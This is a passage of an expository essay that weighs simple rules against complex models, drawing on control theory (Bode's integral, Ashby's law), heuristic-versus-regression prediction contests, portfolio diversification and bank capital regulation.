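Evidence from biology is also indirect. In *A Test of Highly Optimized Tolerance Reveals Fragile Cell-Cycle Mechanisms*, Nayak, Salim and colleagues (2008) looked for this mixture of robustness and fragility in three mathematical models of cell division and linked the fragile mechanisms to the targets of cancer drugs in clinical trials. However, a mechanism that is fragile in a model may not be fragile in a real cell.

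### Feedback and its price

Much of the complexity in aircraft and organisms comes from feedback, in which a system measures its own state and corrects it. If a heater runs at constant power and someone leaves a window open, the room stays cold. Integral feedback solves this by keeping a running total of the gap between the target temperature and the actual one, and setting the heater's power from that total. While the room is too cold, the total grows and the heater's power rises. The power settles only when the gap is zero, so the room reaches its target even if the heater is weaker than its label says, as long as it has enough power in reserve.

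Setting a heater's power from the running total of past temperature errors requires a sensor and a memory, and adds a new way to fail. If the thermometer breaks and always shows a temperature below the target, the total keeps growing and the heater runs at full power even in a hot room. A constant heater can't fail this way because its power doesn't depend on a thermometer.

Even a working controller has a price, which the engineer Hendrik Bode expressed as an integral in 1945. Let S be the size of a disturbance's effect with feedback divided by its size without feedback. S depends on the disturbance's frequency ω. For example, the weather changes the room's temperature slowly, while people opening the door change it quickly. Under certain conditions,

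∫ ln S(ω) dω = 0

where the integral runs over all frequencies from zero up. Grauer, in *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, gives the conditions. The system must be linear, so that doubling a disturbance doubles its effect, and its properties must not change over time. It has one input and one output, must not run away when nobody controls it, and must respond weakly enough to very high frequencies.

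Suppose a controller makes disturbances ten times smaller over one unit of frequency. The natural logarithm of 0.1 is about −2.3, so the rest of the range must contribute +2.3. Spread evenly over ten units, that is 0.23 per unit. Since e^0.23 is about 1.26, the controller amplifies disturbances there by 26%. If only two units are available, disturbances there become about 3.2 times larger. Engineers call this the waterbed effect, because pushing down on a waterbed in one place raises the surface elsewhere.

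The trade-off is worse for a system that would be unstable without control, because the integral is then positive instead of zero. Grauer revisits a calculation by Gunter Stein for the X-29, an experimental plane with forward-swept wings that was unstable without its computers. With Stein's numbers, the worst amplification is at least 73%, compared with 8% for a stable plane with the same hardware and performance. Stein recalled that design teams had argued for years about which of them was doing something wrong, when this short calculation would have shown that the plane was barely controllable to military standards. Grauer questions Stein's estimate of how fast the hardware could usefully respond, which strongly affects the result.

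Complexity doesn't appear in the formula. A more complex controller can control more precisely where the amplification falls, but can't remove it. Csete and Doyle advise putting the amplification where there is little uncertainty, so the designer needs to know which disturbances to expect.

### Having enough responses

The heat-shock response in living cells is a clear case of protective complexity. When a cell overheats, its proteins lose their shape, clump together and stop working, and the damage can spread until the cell dies. The cell responds by making more chaperones, proteins that refold the damaged ones. Zhou and colleagues compare this response to a firebreak. The protection has limits. Microbes live at almost every temperature at which water is liquid, but no single microbe comes close to surviving that whole range.

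The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby stated a general reason for needing such machinery, known as the law of requisite variety. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an entry on the website Principia Cybernetica, sums it up as "only variety can destroy variety". Suppose a squirrel faces eight kinds of attack, each of which requires a different escape. If it knows only four escapes, it can't be safe from all eight. The law puts this as

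V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

V(D) is the variety of the disturbances, V(R) that of the responses and V(E) that of the outcomes. Variety is measured in logarithms, so subtracting varieties is equivalent to dividing the numbers of possibilities. With eight possible attacks and four possible escapes, for example, there are at least two outcomes. K is the variety that passive protection, such as thick fur against changes in the weather, removes. In *Requisite variety and its implications for the control of complex systems*, Ashby relates the law to Claude Shannon's theorem on how much noise a correction channel can remove from a message.

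The law doesn't require a new response for every new danger, because one simple response can work very well against many dangers that have something in common. If none of the eight predators can fit into a hole in a tree, for example, hiding there protects against all of them.

Giving a system more responses also gives it more ways to fail. An immune system defends the body against parasites, but it can also attack the body's own tissue. According to *Degeneracy*, a paper on robustness in biological systems, such a part is worth having only if the conditions it protects against are, taken together, more frequent and harmful than those it makes dangerous. Natural selection can respond only to conditions that have occurred, so a rare danger may have very little influence on which parts evolve.

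### Anticipated and unanticipated disturbances

Complexity can protect a system against anticipated disturbances, while simplicity is said to help with unanticipated ones. Evolution has no foresight, so for an organism, an anticipated disturbance is one that its ancestors met often enough for selection to prepare their descendants for it. Even a large change in the environment can be anticipated in this sense. Squirrels, for example, are prepared for winter because their ancestors went through it many times.

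A simple design can be insensitive to change and still perform poorly. The yield of a randomly planted forest doesn't depend on where the sparks fall, but on a large grid it reaches only about 59% at best. A designed forest that starts above 90% can lose a lot of its yield and still do better.

Designing a system to withstand expected problems sometimes protects it from unexpected ones too. *A Data-driven Approach to Risk-aware Robust Design* (2025) compares engineering designs under expected and altered conditions. The best-performing design failed 8.8% of the time under expected conditions and 14.6% under altered ones. A more cautious design failed 1.6% and 3.1% of the time, but the quantity being minimized was about 3.5 times as high. The cautious design was more robust because it had a safety margin, which both simple and complex designs can have.

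### From forests to choices

Bode's integral hardly applies to a single choice. Someone judging which of two cities is larger isn't correcting a continuing disturbance, so the theorem doesn't imply that doing this well makes them worse at another judgment. Hunger is closer to a thermostat, but animals learn and their brains aren't linear, so the exact balance doesn't carry over. Pasqualetti, Zhao and colleagues (2020) argue in *Fragility Limits Performance in Complex Networks* that large networks can't maximize both efficiency and tolerance of changes in their connections. This result calls for the same caution because it is for networks with linear dynamics.

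Applied to agents, Ashby's law concerns their responses, not their goals. It is a reason to want a rich set of actions, but not a direct reason to want a long reward function. For example, a squirrel that seeks only to be full can still learn many ways to find food.

The forest is the better analogy for decision rules, because a rule can also depend too heavily on a familiar pattern. Suppose someone chooses between two restaurants by five signs, such as a friend's advice or, first on the list, a long line. Each sign always favors one restaurant and is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. Take-the-best stops at the first sign, so it is also right 80% of the time, while tallying, which counts all five, is right 94% of the time. Then a tour company starts sending crowds to bad restaurants, and the long line is right only 20% of the time. Take-the-best falls to 20% until the person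 reorders the signs, while tallying falls only to 85%.

Tallying uses more cues here, but it doesn't have to estimate which is best. It gives some protection even when no one knows where trouble will start, as an even grid of firebreaks does. But if one change reversed all five signs, tallying would be right only 6% of the time, because the signs would fail together, as Ariane's two computers did.

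## Prediction contests: simple rules against complex models on new data

Researchers have compared simple rules with statistical models on many real questions with known answers, such as which of two cities has more people. In *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996) proposed take-the-best and tested it in an early contest of this kind.

### Two rules and two cities

As described earlier, take-the-best goes through the cues in order of validity (its search rule), stops at the first cue that tells the two options apart (its stopping rule), and picks the option that this cue favors (its decision rule). If no cue tells them apart, it guesses. The validity of a cue is

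validity = R / (R + W)

where R and W are the numbers of right and wrong answers the cue gives in the pairs it tells apart. Suppose that in 20 pairs of known cities, only one of the two has a soccer team in the top league, and that this city is the larger one in 17 of them. The cue's validity is then 17/20, or 0.85.

Here are two invented German cities:

| Cue | Validity | Altfeld | Neudorf |
|---|---|---|---|
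| Exposition site | 0.90 | yes | yes |
| Soccer team in the top league | 0.85 | yes | no |
| Intercity train | 0.80 | no | yes |
| State capital | 0.75 | no | no |
| University | 0.70 | no | yes |

Both cities have an exposition site, so take-the-best moves on to the next cue, the soccer team. Only Altfeld has one, so the rule picks Altfeld without using the last three cues. Tallying counts two cues for Altfeld and three for Neudorf, so it picks Neudorf.

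The better answer depends on how the cues are related. If their errors are independent, the soccer team favors Altfeld by odds of 0.85 to 0.15, or about 5.7 to 1. The train favors Neudorf by 4 to 1 and the university by about 2.3 to 1, which multiply to 9.3 to 1. Neudorf is then larger with a probability of about 62%. This method is called naive Bayes. But if nearly every city with a university also has an intercity train, the university adds little information to the train, and Altfeld is more likely to be larger. Neither heuristic checks for this overlap. Regression accounts for it but has to estimate it from data.

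### The contest on 20 data sets

In the 1970s, the psychologist Robyn Dawes and others found that equal weights (tallying) often predict about as well as regression. According to Gigerenzer and Brighton, distinguished members of Dawes's audiences called this impossible. The early comparisons were flawed because they tested regression, but not tallying, on cases that hadn't been used to fit it.

Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein corrected this in 1999 with a contest on 20 data sets, half of them from a textbook on regression. The questions included which of two Chicago high schools has the higher dropout rate and which of two houses sold for more. The researchers split each data set in half at random, let every method learn from one half, and scored it on pairs from the other half. They did this 1,000 times. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000), in *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart*,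 give the averages:

| Method | Cues consulted | Correct on old data | Correct on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimalist | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |

Minimalist is take-the-best with the cues in random order. Regression was the most accurate on the data it was fitted to, but its accuracy fell by nine percentage points on new data, while that of take-the-best fell by four. Gigerenzer and his coworkers had expected take-the-best to do slightly worse than regression. When they asked audiences to guess the result, experienced decision theorists guessed that take-the-best would be 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate, and nobody guessed that it would be more accurate.

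However, the margin over regression depends on how the cues are coded. The researchers had turned every numerical cue into a yes-or-no cue by cutting it at the median, so a house's living space, for example, became "above the middle" or "below the middle". Katsikopoulos, Schooler and Hertwig, in *The Robust Beauty of Ordinary Information*, also give results with the original numbers. On new data, regression then rises from 68% to 76% and take-the-best from 71% to 76%, so they tie. With the yes-or-no cues, naive Bayes gets 73%, which is better than either heuristic.

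A tie is still remarkable, because with the original numbers take-the-best nearly always decides by its first cue. Two houses almost never have exactly the same living space. With half the data to learn from, one good cue was about as accurate as a weighted sum of all of them. This result doesn't support the usual, stronger claim that the simple rule is more accurate.

The count of 2.4 cues against 7.7 covers only the cues that a method consults when it makes a decision, but take-the-best first has to learn the order of all the cues. The psychologists Peter Juslin and Magnus Persson calculated that, for 83 German cities and nine cues, checking every cue on all 3,403 pairs of cities (83 × 82 / 2) requires 30,627 comparisons.

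Todd and Gigerenzer describe a procedure that the statistician Leo Breiman and colleagues designed for sorting heart attack patients with at most three questions. A patient whose systolic blood pressure falls below 91 in the first day is at high risk. Otherwise, a patient under 62.5 years old is at low risk, and an older one is at high risk only if the heart is beating unusually fast. The procedure was more accurate than some complex statistical methods. A doctor can use it in seconds, but finding the three questions and their cutoffs may take a lot of data and computing.

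### Learning from ten objects or fewer

Katsikopoulos and colleagues replied that a decision maker can find a usable cue order with very little data. They reran the contest on 19 of the 20 data sets, giving each method two to ten objects to learn from and repeating each test 5,000 times. With two objects, tallying was the most accurate method, slightly ahead of take-the-best with the original numbers. With three to ten objects, that version of take-the-best was the most accurate, by more than five percentage points on average. After learning from seven objects, it was right 74% of the time, close to the 76% it reaches after learning from half of each data set.

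Regression did badly on samples this small. With yes-or-no cues, it never beat Minimalist, which picks its cues at random. Even with the cues' original numerical values, it overtook tallying only when the sample reached nine objects.

Take-the-best succeeds here even though it usually ranked the cues in the wrong order. With samples of two to eight objects, it was more likely to misplace all three of the most valid cues than to place any of them correctly. Its accuracy was also only weakly related to how closely the learned order matched the true one (the correlation never exceeded 0.2).

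The direction of each cue, such as whether a larger lot goes with a higher or a lower price, mattered much more. Two objects were enough to get a cue's direction right about 60% of the time, and ten objects about 80%. This fits the earlier finding by Parpart and colleagues that regression beats tallying when both are given the directions in advance. Much of the heuristics' advantage on tiny samples seems to come from having little to learn besides the cue directions.

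### Neural networks, and how the test changed the winner

Ordinary regression is a fairly weak benchmark, since it can only add up weighted cues. In 2003, Chater et al. compared take-the-best with four stronger models on the German city problem. They used a small neural network with two hidden units, the decision-tree program C4.5, and two models that judged a new pair of cities by its similarity to stored pairs. One of these last two copied the answer from the most similar pair, and the other took a weighted vote.

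Take-the-best was the most accurate when the methods had learned from few of the comparisons and slightly behind when they had learned from most of them. Chater et al. called its performance impressive but noted that all the methods scored about the same, which makes the city problem a poor way to tell them apart.

But they had scored every method on all 6,806 comparisons (each pair of cities in both orders), including the ones that method had learned from. Chater et al. describe the 1996 contest as testing on the whole set of cities too. A program that memorized 80% of the comparisons and guessed the rest at random would score 90% on the full set but only 50% on new comparisons. The real models couldn't memorize cities this way because their only inputs were the differences between cue values. Still, testing on old data favors whichever method fits its sample most closely, and this advantage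 increases as the sample grows.

Henry Brighton reanalyzed the contest in 2006 and scored the methods only on new cases. Take-the-best beat every other method at every sample size, including CART, a second tree-building program that Brighton had added. Gigerenzer and Brighton report that similar results were typical across 20 data sets. When Brighton made take-the-best order its cues by the greedy method described earlier, its accuracy dropped to the level of the trees and networks. This is good evidence that ignoring the overlap between cues helped on these data.

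It is less clear whether the competing models performed as well as they could have. Chater et al. used the first training settings they tried for the neural network, but for the weighted-vote model they tried many values of its one adjustable number and kept the one that scored best on the test. They also mention simulations by Persson and Juslin in which ridge regression, which shrinks its weights toward zero, beat take-the-best on small amounts of city data. A small sample therefore favors take-the-best over methods that fit the sample too closely, but not over every method that uses all the cues.

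Chater et al. also questioned whether a rule that uses fewer cues is a more plausible account of how people think. A person who looks up facts one at a time saves effort by stopping early. But the brain seems to combine many cues at once when it understands speech or controls movement, and a network that works in parallel can use nine cues as quickly as one.

### When the sample grows

Parpart and colleagues reanalyzed data on house prices and found that which method predicted better depended on the sample size. The data cover 22 houses in Erie, Pennsylvania, which form 231 pairs, and ten cues, including the number of bedrooms, the living space and the property tax. Take-the-best predicted the remaining pairs better than regression when both methods were trained on 20 pairs, but regression was better when they were trained on 100.

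The 100 training pairs contain less information than their number suggests because they come from only 22 houses. Each house would appear in about nine of them, so the test mostly measures predictions about new pairings of familiar houses. The contest by Czerlinski and colleagues was harder in this respect because it kept the test objects out of the training half. Regression might need more than 100 pairs to overtake take-the-best on houses absent from the training data.

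Parpart and colleagues found that, on each of the 20 data sets, at least one model between tallying and regression beat tallying. This held whether the models learned from 10, 20 or 115 pairs, though two data sets were too small for the 115-pair test. The original contest didn't include these intermediate models, so it couldn't show that ignoring the weights is better than using them cautiously.

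### Predicting 484 life outcomes

The classic contests used small data sets and methods that are now old. In October, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) ran a far larger one, described in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*. Their data came from a study that has followed children born in large US cities between 1998 and 2000. They used more than 15,000 features recorded between birth and age nine to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, such as whether a teenager had taken honors courses and how much the household earned. They worked with 2,121 families, half the sample, and held back the other half for a later check.

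For each outcome, they combined two ways of scaling the data, ten ways of selecting up to 50 features, and 17 kinds of model, including neural networks and boosted decision trees. Varying the settings produced up to 15,160 models per outcome. They picked the best combination on one part of the data and scored it on another. The simple model used for comparison was a regression on the single feature most strongly associated with the outcome in the training data.

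They measured accuracy by

R² = 1 − (squared error of the model) / (squared error of guessing the average)

so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. The complex procedure had a median R² of only 0.03, and its median gain over the one-feature regression was 0.01.

No method can gain much on outcomes that hardly anything predicts, so the more predictable outcomes are a fairer test. In the most predictable tenth, the complex procedure had a median R² of 0.35 and a median gain of 0.06, which is a real improvement but a small one for thousands of models.

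For 31% of the outcomes, the complex procedure did worse than the one-feature regression, even though that regression was among the candidates it could select. With so many candidates and so few families, some models look best by luck, and the procedure sometimes selected one of those. Using data to choose between models therefore adds its own variance.

The clearest exceptions were two measures of height. For height as measured by the interviewer, the best single feature was the child's sex, with an R² of 0.33, while the complex procedure reached 0.62. Cantrell and colleagues then added the child's height percentile at age nine by hand, and the regression on these two features also reached 0.62. For height as the teenagers reported it, two features reached 0.58 and the complex procedure 0.61. The complex models' advantage came mostly from the fact that tall children become tall teenagers.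 Someone who already knows this needs only two features, but the simple procedure did not select the second one on its own.

The one-feature regression is also simple only in its final form, because a computer had to search thousands of features to find that one. Take-the-best similarly requires ranking the cues before ignoring most of them.

Cantrell and colleagues qualify their conclusion. They used standard methods and one automated procedure, and someone who worked on a single outcome might do better. But on the few outcomes they could compare, their procedure did about as well as the winners of an earlier competition with hundreds of researchers. They predicted six years ahead, and shorter forecasts may be easier. Flexible models may also gain more from government registers, which cover far more people.

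Data on more people doesn't always make up for missing information about them. Cantrell and colleagues cite a study of births and adoptions in which a small survey predicted better than a large register, mainly because the survey had asked people whether they intended to have children.

### Complex models trained in advance

The newest kind of model for tabular data may be the most serious challenge to simple rules on small samples, but Cantrell and colleagues didn't test it. The best-known example is TabPFN, which Noah Hollmann and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2025 as a tool for accurate predictions on small datasets. A successor, TabPFN-3, followed in 2026.

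TabPFN is a large neural network trained on millions of artificial tables to predict some entries in each table from the others. For real data, a user gives it the rows with known answers along with the new rows, and it predicts the missing answers without adjusting its parameters.

TabPFN has vastly more parameters than a regression, but it doesn't estimate any of them from a new table, so they add no variance, like the inborn responses discussed earlier. The network needs only enough data to identify which patterns from its training the table resembles, so a small table can suffice. In effect, the network has a detailed prior that the data can still update, which is what Parpart and colleagues recommend in place of heuristics.

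TabPFN's accuracy depends on how closely the artificial tables it was trained on resemble the real one. Cantrell and colleagues think TabPFN might improve on their predictions, but call its performance in their setting an open question. Comparing take-the-best with TabPFN on the 20 classic data sets would test simplicity much better than showing again that it beats ordinary regression.

### When each side wins

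Early work reviewed by Gigerenzer and Brighton found that tallying tends to beat regression when the cues explain at most half of the variation in the outcome, there are no more than ten objects per cue, and the cues are correlated. The life-outcomes study easily meets the first two conditions, since only nine of its 484 outcomes had an R² above 0.5 and it had more features than families. Its complex models would therefore have had trouble predicting the outcomes even if they were well suited to larger data sets. Take-the-best does well when one cue is much better than the rest, or when the other cues mostly repeat its information.

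Complex models do better when the combination of cues matters and there is enough data to estimate how the cues work together. Todd and Gigerenzer describe an experiment on judging what another creature intends, such as chasing or courting, from the way it moves. A neural network that combined all the motion cues was right in over 80% of the trials. A heuristic that used half the cues, ruling out possibilities one cue at a time, was right in about two-thirds. Trained human observers did about as well as the heuristic, so it may be a good model of people, but it was much less accurate than the network.

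Almost all of these contests test robustness to noise, not to change. The new houses were in the same town as the old ones, and the teenagers in the test data were born in the same years as those in the training data. Cantrell and colleagues warn that patterns can shift over time, so their models might do worse on a later generation. The one-feature regression might also do worse for the same reason.

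Todd and Gigerenzer argue that simple rules should also cope well with change, because the most important cues tend to stay important. For example, April brings showers to northern places year after year, while May flowers depend on rain, temperature, insects and other things that vary. This is plausible for the weather, but the strongest cue can also be the one that changes, as when the tour company in the earlier example sent crowds to bad restaurants. Splitting one data set in half can't show how often that happens.

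Another experiment by Katsikopoulos and colleagues comes closest to testing the effect of change. They asked 50 students in Berlin about the cues in ten of the data sets, most of which the students knew nothing about. The students had to say, for instance, whether a higher speed limit goes with more accidents or fewer, and they got 67% of the directions right. The researchers then ran take-the-best with the directions most students chose, which tested a rule based on general experience in a new setting.

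In seven of the data sets, this version was right 68% of the time, the same as take-the-best after learning from half the data. In the other three, on highway accidents, fuel consumption and the sleep of mammals, it was right only 42% of the time, which is worse than chance. The researchers separated these three after seeing where the students went wrong, so the division doesn't help predict when intuition will fail. Highway stretches with lower speed limits had more accidents, perhaps because road authorities set low limits on dangerous roads. Ten stretches of road might have been enough for a rule that could still learn to correct some of these mistakes.

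## Field records from investing and bank regulation

Financial records test robustness to change better than most prediction contests do, because a rule fitted to past years has to work in later ones. People also react to the rules, as when banks rearrange their loans to suit the way regulators measure risk.

### Fifty assets and 1,325 estimates

In 1952, the economist Harry Markowitz worked out how to divide money among risky assets for an investor who cares only about the average return and its variance. His method, mean-variance optimization, chooses the amounts x that maximize

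xᵀμ − (a/2) xᵀΣx

Here μ lists each asset's expected return above that of a safe investment, Σ is a table of variances and covariances, and a measures the investor's dislike of risk. A covariance measures how strongly two assets rise and fall together. The solution is x = Σ⁻¹μ/a.

With 50 assets, the investor has to estimate 50 means, 50 variances and 1,225 covariances (50 × 49 / 2, one for each pair of assets). The formula treats all these estimates as exact.

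DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, tested how much estimation errors harm optimized portfolios. An earlier draft, *1/N* (2006), gives an example with two assets that each return 8% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 20% and a correlation of 0.99. The best choice is to put half the money in each. But if the investor estimates the first asset's return at 9%, the optimization formula recommends putting 635% of the money in it and −535% in the other, which means selling borrowed shares (short-selling). Because the two assets move almost in step, buying one and short-selling the other appears to add return with hardly any risk.

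The simplest alternative is to put the same amount in every asset, which requires no estimates. The idea is at least as old as the Talmud, which advises people to keep a third of their wealth in land, a third in merchandise and a third at hand. According to *Taking uncertainty seriously* (Aikman, Galesic and colleagues, 2014), Markowitz himself split his money equally when investing for retirement.

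### Equal splitting against 14 models

DeMiguel and his coauthors compared splitting money equally among assets with 14 optimizing models on seven data sets of monthly returns. Each month, they fitted the models to the previous 120 months of data and recorded each portfolio's return in the next month. Many of the models corrected for estimation error, for example by pulling the estimated means toward a common value. None of the 14 models was consistently better than equal splitting.

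The draft gives the Sharpe ratios, which divide a portfolio's average return above the safe rate by its standard deviation. Here are three of the data sets:

| Assets | Optimization with hindsight | Optimization on new months | Equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| US stock sectors | 0.385 | 0.079 | 0.188 |
| National stock indexes | 0.209 | −0.072 | 0.128 |
| US stocks grouped by size and value | 0.536 | −0.003 | 0.175 |

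An investor who knew the averages and covariances of returns in advance would have done much better by optimizing. For an investor without that knowledge, plain optimization did worse than equal splitting. On a data set of US industries, it produced holdings between −3,797,409% and +969,094% of the investor's money.

The strongest competitors to equal splitting ignored only part of the information. One used the covariances to find the portfolio with the lowest variance, but ignored the estimated means and ruled out selling borrowed shares. It had a higher Sharpe ratio than equal splitting on four of the six data sets for which the draft gives results, though only one of these differences was statistically significant. Means are the hardest part to estimate, so it makes sense to drop them first. A mixture of the equal split and a minimum-variance portfolio also did better on four data sets,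 again with one significant difference. This resembles Ana's bus ride, where averaging two estimates often gave a lower error than relying on one.

### Three thousand months

DeMiguel and colleagues also calculated how much data optimization needs. If only the means are unknown, it does better than equal splitting on average when

S² − E² > N/M

S is the Sharpe ratio of the best possible portfolio, E is that of the equal split, N is the number of assets and M is the number of months of data. The left side is the possible gain from optimizing, and the right side is the loss from estimating the means. If S is 0.15 and E is 0.12, the left side is 0.0081, so 25 assets require about 3,090 months of data and 50 require about 6,170.

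The researchers got similar numbers when they used values based on the US stock market and treated the covariances as unknown too. The record would have to cover about 3,000 months (250 years) for 25 assets and 6,000 months (500 years) for 50. Even if such records existed, the oldest returns would be of little use for predicting how today's companies will perform. *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* examines this problem, in which a complex model needs a long record but a long record includes periods when the market behaved differently.

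Optimizing a portfolio is easier with fewer assets. In the data set with three assets, several optimizing models did slightly better than equal splitting on a measure that subtracts a penalty for risk from the average return. *Optimal Portfolio Size* (2025) gives estimation error as a reason to hold fewer assets, even though in theory a wider choice can only help.

Chris Kirby and Barbara Ostdiek objected in *It's All in the Timing* (2012) that the contest focused on portfolios with unusually high estimation risk and a lot of trading. They proposed less aggressive rules that did better than equal splitting even after high trading costs. Many other rules have had similar success, but Li warns in *Sample Selection Bias and 1/N* that a rule can look good because of the few data sets its inventors tried it on. Li collected 13 such rules to test on many data sets.

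Equal splitting also makes an assumption about the world, since it is optimal if each asset's expected return is proportional to the risk it adds to the equal portfolio. Like tallying, it therefore works like a very strong prior. The result also depends on which assets are listed. An investor who splits equally among nine stock funds and one bond fund will have 90% in stocks, but only 50% if offered one fund of each kind. DeMiguel and his coauthors propose equal splitting as a benchmark that more sophisticated methods should have to beat, not as a recommendation to investors.

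### Twelve thousand predictors and twelve months

Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2024) argue nearly the opposite in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*. They prove that simple models can severely understate how predictable returns are, compared with models that have more parameters than observations. Their argument is related to double descent, the second fall in error described earlier.

In their main test, Kelly and colleagues predict the next month's return on the US stock market from 15 variables, including last month's return. They multiply the variables by random numbers, add up the results, and take the sine and cosine of the total. Doing this 6,000 times gives 12,000 predictors. They fit a weight to each predictor using as few as 12 months of returns, and the resulting strategy invests more in stocks when the forecast is higher. In an earlier version of the paper, they describe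 the gains over simpler models as economically large and statistically significant.

It would be astonishing if 12 months were enough to learn this much about such noisy returns. Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, found a simpler explanation. When a regression has more predictors than months, its forecast is a weighted average of the returns in those months. With thousands of these random predictors, the weights depend on how similar the 15 variables were in each past month to their present values. Before some adjustments, this similarity is

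similarity = exp(−2d²)

where d is the distance between the two sets of values. A month at distance 0.5 has a similarity of 0.61, while one at distance 1 has only 0.14.

Most of the variables change slowly, so the most recent months are usually the most similar to the present and get the largest weights. In effect, the model bets that the market's recent direction will continue. When the variables are volatile, even last month looks quite different, so the weights shrink and the model makes smaller bets. Nagel expressed this as a simple rule with 12 steadily declining weights and an adjustment for volatility. The rule performed comparably to the model with 12,000 predictors.

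The large model's forecasts resembled this rule, but two tests by Nagel are strong evidence that the model wasn't learning much from its 12 months of data. It had a built-in tendency to follow recent trends, which happened to suit the historical market. In the first test, Nagel altered the returns so that falls tended to follow rises. The model still followed recent trends and lost money. In the second, Nagel removed most of the predictive information from the 15 variables but kept their slow movement and their changes in volatility. The model did nearly as well as before.

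Nagel also reviews other criticisms. Jonathan Berk objected that the published Sharpe ratios are averages over 1,000 sets of random numbers, so no investor could have earned them. Daniel Buncic combined the forecasts from the different sets before measuring performance, and the advantage of larger models disappeared. Kelly and Malamud replied that an average of many small models is itself a complex model.

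In *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, their longer answer, Malamud and Kelly (2025) say the criticisms have little bearing on their theory or results. They distinguish a model's "nominal" complexity from its "effective" complexity. This distinction is useful, but it weakens the slogan "virtue of complexity". If a model with 12,000 parameters behaves almost exactly like a short rule, its success isn't good evidence that complexity helps.

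The theory could still be right about models with more data. Nagel accepts that, with a very long record, the same method could look for similar conditions decades ago and learn what followed them, but suspects that even several decades of data may be too little. *Limits To (Machine) Learning* (2025) tries to estimate how much predictability models miss because their data are limited. If that can be done reliably, a poor forecast won't by itself show that returns are unpredictable. The argument continued in 2026, when *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* and *Is sophistication a panacea?* both examined this kind of model.

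### Two measures of a bank's safety

A bank's capital is, roughly, the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. The leverage ratio compares it with everything the bank owns:

leverage ratio = capital / total assets

A risk-weighted ratio counts safer assets for less:

risk-weighted ratio = capital / sum of (risk weight × asset)

Basel I, an international agreement from 1988, required banks to hold capital equal to at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets. It weighted corporate loans at 100%, mortgages at 50% and the government debt of rich countries at 0%. A bank with $4 billion of capital could hold up to $50 billion of corporate loans, up to $100 billion of mortgages or any amount of that government debt. Basel II, published in 2004, allowed banks to estimate risks with their own models. Aikman and colleagues write that the number of calculations required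 for a large bank grew within a generation from single figures to hundreds of thousands or millions.

Haldane and Madouros (2012), two Bank of England officials, criticized this trend in *The Dog and the Frisbee*. A dog catches a Frisbee by running at a speed that keeps its angle of gaze roughly constant, without doing any physics. Haldane and Madouros argued that regulators facing a complicated financial system might also do better with simple rules. Their evidence included a comparison of capital measures before the financial crisis, which Aikman and colleagues later extended.

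The extended version covers 116 banks in 25 countries, nearly all those with more than $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006. By the end of 2009, 42 of them had failed, counting banks that survived only through major government support. Before the crisis, the median leverage ratio was 3.5% among the banks that failed and 4.7% among those that survived. The median risk-weighted ratios were much closer, at 7.9% and 8.3%.

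The researchers then found the cutoff for each measure that best separated the two groups. Leverage ratios below 4.15% included 74% of the failures and 35% of the survivors, a difference of about 39 percentage points. The difference for the risk-weighted ratio was about 22 points. The Swiss bank UBS, which needed a rescue, had a leverage ratio of only 1.7%. But the American bank Wachovia had a healthy-looking ratio of 5.6% and still failed, partly because of its risky mortgages, which a leverage ratio treats like any other asset.

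This is good evidence that the risk weights of the time were poor, but weaker evidence against complexity. The banks were still reporting under Basel I, whose weights were crude, so the comparison didn't test the elaborate models of Basel II. It also covers a single crisis, and the researchers chose the cutoffs after seeing which banks failed. In *Predicting bank failures*, Yang studied 417 failures between 2008 and 2012 and found that the leverage ratio was the better predictor for large banks, while both ratios mattered for smaller ones.

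Aikman and colleagues also tried combining several measures. They fitted a short series of yes-or-no questions and a regression to 70% of the banks and tested both on the rest, repeating this 1,000 times. When a computer chose the order of the questions, the regression did better than the questions with four measures but tended to do worse with three. The researchers' own ordering did slightly better than the computer's, but they had chosen it knowing how the measures had performed in the crisis.

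### When memories of the last crisis fade

To test the more elaborate models, Aikman and colleagues simulated long histories of loan defaults by rearranging ten-year blocks of real data from 1920 to 2011. The model-based rule estimated the chance of default from the previous five years and set the required capital accordingly. Under its formula, losses should exceed capital about once in 1,000 years, but in the simulation they did so about once in 100 years.

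Once more than five years had passed since the last crisis, the estimated risk fell and so did the required capital, which left banks unprepared for the next crisis. Under two simpler rules, a typical portfolio never ran short of capital. One rule required the same capital for every corporate loan, and the other used a few fixed weights based on credit ratings.

The simpler rules had required more capital, so the first comparison was unfair. But the rule based on credit ratings still did better with its weights scaled down to require the same average capital as the model. With one weight for all loans, however, losses on the riskiest loans exceeded capital in 30% of years, compared with about 6% under the model, because the fixed requirement was far too low for them.

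The model came close to its target when it used about 20 years of data. Setting a minimum value for the estimated default risk also helped a lot. The best design may therefore be a model with a simple limit on the size of its errors. However, the simulated banks never tried to get around the rules.

### Gaming both measures

Banks do try to lower their measured risk, and a detailed measure gives them more ways to do it. Under Basel II, a bank that used its own model could need less capital if the model estimated a lower chance of default for its borrowers. Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig studied records of individual loans in Germany in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022) and found that banks' models systematically underestimated how many borrowers would default. Loans made under the model-based rules had lower risk weights than other loans but defaulted more often.

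Banks charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that they knew about the extra risk and left it out of the numbers they gave regulators, rather than honestly failing to predict a recession. This failure of robustness to optimization resembles what AI researchers call reward hacking.

Simple measures have loopholes too. Basel I gave every corporate loan the same risk weight, so a bank could earn more by keeping its riskiest loans and selling the safer ones. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, banks also built up large holdings of assets with low weights, so the regulators' measure left out much of their risk.

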